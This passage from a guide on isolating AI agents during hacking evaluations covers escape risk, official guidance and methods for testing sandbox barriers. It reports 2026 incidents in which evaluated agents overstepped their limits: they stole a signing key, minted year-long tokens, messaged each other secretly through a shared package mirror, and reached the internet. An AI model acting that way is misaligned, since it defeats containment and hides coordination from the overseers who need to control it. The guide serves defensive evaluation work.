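The team's 0.1 mostly reflects its doubt about whether a barrier has a flaw that the agent can exploit. If the flaw exists, every run can use it, so 0.001 is not a rate of one escape in every 1,000 runs. With the shared credential, there is about a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 runs have a way out and a 95 per cent chance that none do.

Shared findings make this worse. Suppose instead that every run has an independent 0.1 chance of beating each barrier it tries. If every agent starts from scratch, one of them has to beat all three barriers in a single run, which would take 1,000 runs on average. If each agent can start where the last one stopped, the agents need only three successes between them, at an average of ten attempts each. Those 30 attempts take about 28 runs, because an agent that beats one barrier can try the next in the same run.

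OpenAI's agents benefited from this on 19 July, when they used a signing key that other agents had stolen six days earlier. Keeping runs apart is therefore a separate barrier, and in this example it makes an escape take about 36 times as many runs. The probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of an undiscovered flaw. They are useful for comparing two layouts, but a team should not quote them as measures of how safe either one is.

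### Objections to relying on isolation

An isolated test is less realistic, because real attackers can search the web and download the tools they need. If the test therefore understates a model's ability, the model's developer may release it with too few safeguards. This objection is strong for tests of skills that involve the live internet, such as researching an unfamiliar product, and for tests in which the agent has to find its own tools. It is weak for the web shop, because each run can have its own offline package collection.

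AISI gave its agents open internet access in July 2026 to measure what they could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. But it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so open access was not the only way to get useful results. Open access can also make an agent look more capable than it is, because the agent may find the answer online. A team that worries about realism can run some tasks with a few permitted hosts and others with only offline tools, then read the transcripts of failed runs to see which tools the agent looked for and could not get.

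Others object that unknown flaws will defeat any barrier, so developers should focus on monitoring agents or on alignment, which means training models to behave as their developers intend. The mirror at OpenAI had several such flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that containment has taken most of its engineering effort on agent security and has produced many of its most surprising failures. Monitoring has also had some promising results. OpenAI's products offer a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. OpenAI tested this reviewer on a set of runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

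But an unknown flaw is a danger only in software the agent can reach, so a team that removes a mirror does not have to find its flaws. Monitors can have unknown flaws too, and they work only if somebody acts on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June. Alignment is an even weaker safeguard when testing a new model, since nobody yet knows how it behaves. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and not to depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

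This objection is strongest for agents that do real work. An office assistant has to send real email, so isolation cannot stop it from sending a harmful message. Safety there depends more on monitoring and human approval, as it does in any test that needs the live internet.

A third view, that disconnecting everything makes these rules unnecessary, is only partly right. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers a disconnected environment with pre-downloaded tools the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work. That suits a self-contained hacking test run by a team that has the model on its own hardware. But an outside evaluator usually has to call a model on its developer's servers, so the controller needs at least one connection. Disconnection also does not separate runs from one another.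 OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in the mirror two weeks before they used it to reach the internet.

### Matching isolation to risk

AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to building evaluation systems, describes the aim of isolation as "matching containment to the risk of the work". The risk depends on how capable the model is, which safeguards the team has switched off, and what an agent could damage if it got out. But a hacking test is meant to measure how capable the model is, so the team has to choose the level of containment before it has that measurement.

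METR avoids much of this guesswork by telling users to run every evaluation at Hawk's strict level, and to use the standard level only for tasks that cannot run there. Starting at the strict level is better because a team then needs a specific reason to weaken a barrier and can compensate for that one change.

The NCSC has published a four-level scale for network restrictions. According to Turner, it runs from unrestricted access to no external network at all, with the model hosted locally. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, with no isolation, to dedicated hardware. The two scales are separate, so a team can't make up for a weak network rule by buying a separate machine. For the web-shop team, the choice might look like this:

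| Test | Network | Where the agent's commands run | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the shop's code, using a public model with its usual safeguards | A few named hosts, for reading only | A hardened sandbox on a shared machine | Someone reads a sample of transcripts |
| Breaking into the shop, using a model the team has tested before | The target and an offline package collection | A separate virtual machine for each component | Alarms that reach someone who can stop the run |
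| Breaking into a company network, using a new model with its safeguards off | The simulated network only | Dedicated machines in an otherwise empty account | Live monitoring by staff who are at work |

Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The dates of the 2026 incidents support this advice. The behaviour that AISI discovered on a Tuesday had begun on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alert came on Sunday 19 July.

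### Official guidance in 2026

The most detailed government guidance predates the July incidents. On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

In the full text, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the privileges its task requires and its own identity with its own keys. They also recommend issuing credentials for powerful actions when the agent needs them and replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones. On segmentation, they advise putting high-risk agents in separate domains and giving agents no write access to logs.

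One of their invented cases combines several failures. A company that uses an agent to sort customer support requests gives a third-party scheduling component broad access without a proper review. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, so the attacker can use the agent to manage customers' accounts. The company's agents aren't properly separated, so the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

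To prevent this, the agencies want a central service to check permission for every request. That makes it easier to withdraw access quickly, but the service can become a common cause of failure if every barrier depends on it. The web-shop team could use such a service and still keep a network rule that the service cannot change.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A hacking test of a new model is risky and sensitive, so a team that runs one should treat the agencies' recommendations as a minimum. The NCSC's later advice fits such tests better, though it is interim and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August and links it to the recent incidents.

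### Testing the web-shop layout

A configuration file records what the team intended, but the running system may differ. METR states that Hawk "does not yet run a pre-flight sandbox-escape probe" and does not automatically validate the configuration before a hacking test, so the team has to do both itself. It should start with one small run, using made-up credentials, on machines where a successful escape would do no harm.

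The team should read the rules from the running system and compare them with the exchanges it meant to permit. On Hawk, METR advises generating the sandbox's final settings and checking the lists of permitted names, addresses and network groups. When Hawk's egress proxy serves the sandbox, the list of permitted names in those settings is empty, and the real list is in the proxy's own network policy. Someone who read only the sandbox's settings would wrongly conclude that it had no internet access.

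*Attempt forbidden connections.* The team sets up a server it owns on the internet and tries to reach it from inside. In these commands, `probe.example.net` stands for that server:

```sh
# as root on the attack machine
curl --noproxy '*' --max-time 5 http://probe.example.net/run17-direct
curl --max-time 5 http://probe.example.net/run17-proxy
getent hosts run17-lookup.probe.example.net
```

The first command tries a direct connection, the second uses any proxy the sandbox has, and the third looks up a name. None of them should leave a trace on the team's server or on the name server for its domain. The team should rely on those outside logs more than on the output in the sandbox. In one of Hawk's network modes, every ordinary name gets a stand-in address, whether or not the host exists, and the proxy accepts a connection before it has reached the destination, so a script that counted accepted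 connections would report openings that do not exist. The logs can also miss a real opening if the team's server is broken, so the team should first run the same commands from a connected machine to check that they leave a trace.

It then repeats the attempts from the web server and the mirror, since the agent may control both, and adds the internal destinations:

| From | Should work | Should fail |
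|---|---|---|
| Attack machine | The web server; package downloads from the mirror | The controller, the results store, the metadata service, other runs and the internet |
| Web server | Replies to the attack machine | Any connection it opens itself |
| Package mirror | Replies to package requests | Any connection it opens itself, including one to fetch a missing package |

This table applies when each run has its own offline mirror. To test indirect routes, the team tries to fetch a page from the probe server through each intermediary, using every function that accepts an address.

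To test whether secrets can leak, the team puts markers, which are unique, worthless strings, wherever a real secret would be, such as in the controller's key file, the credential proxy and the folder used to build the images. With administrator access on the attack machine and the web server, the team then searches files, environment variables, running processes and every reply it can get from a proxy. If a marker turns up, a real secret could have leaked by the same path.

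The search has to include encoded forms, because Hawk's proxy sends some passwords in base64, which rewrites data as plain letters and digits. The team should also search for its own name and its staff's names, because in AISI's OpenClaw test, domain names in the network settings and security certificates referred to the institute.

To check that one run cannot affect another, the team starts two runs and has the first leave a different marker in each place it can write, including file names, folder names and the names of packages it requests. The second run then looks for the markers, as does a third run started after the first has ended. The team should also have the first run fill its disk and flood the shared services with requests, to see whether the second slows down or fails.

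This test could have warned OpenAI early. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April, three weeks before an agent left the first message there. But after the July repairs, agents communicated through folder names and without logging in, so a test that only tried to upload files with the old credential would probably have missed the new channel.

To test revocation, the team starts a large download, a series of model calls and repeated writes to the results store, then revokes the credential behind each and measures how long the work continues. A service may accept a revoked token until the token expires, keep an open connection alive, or rely on an earlier permission check. The team should record the longest delay, because an intruder could keep working for that long after the credential is revoked.

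The test should also cover any credentials an agent could have created with the first credential. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's mirror to issue access tokens valid for a year. After they stole the mirror's signing key, revoking credentials would not have stopped them unless OpenAI also replaced the key.

The team should then practise stopping everything. Hawk has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that removes it at once, and the team needs to know which to use in an emergency. The NCSC warns that operators may have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stop its process. The team also needs a complete list of what is running. OpenAI had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down by 23 July, but six days later it found another version of the model and shut that down as well.

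### What a pass shows

Passing a test shows that particular attempts from particular starting points failed against the configuration in place that day. This is good evidence that the setup has no ordinary mistakes, such as a missing firewall rule or a key left in an image. Such mistakes caused several of the 2026 incidents. But passing is weak evidence that no undiscovered flaws remain. For example, OpenAI's rebuilt mirror withstood three attempts to reach outside addresses before an agent got through.

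The team can look for unknown flaws by giving a capable agent the job of escaping. OpenAI is building tools to do this continuously with its own models. Even if 300 such attempts all fail, the true chance of escape could still be about 1 per cent per run, because at that rate 300 failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. An evaluation of 1,000 runs would then produce ten escapes on average. The risk could be higher if the real agents are more capable or persistent than the one in the test, or if they share what they find.

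A pass also goes out of date. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. The team should therefore repeat the scripted tests before every sensitive evaluation and after any change to the network, images or credentials, and repeat the escape attempts whenever it gets a stronger model. It should also check that each test ran, because a skipped test produces no failures. METR's tests of its own container rules, for example, are skipped unless the developer supplies a cluster to run them on.
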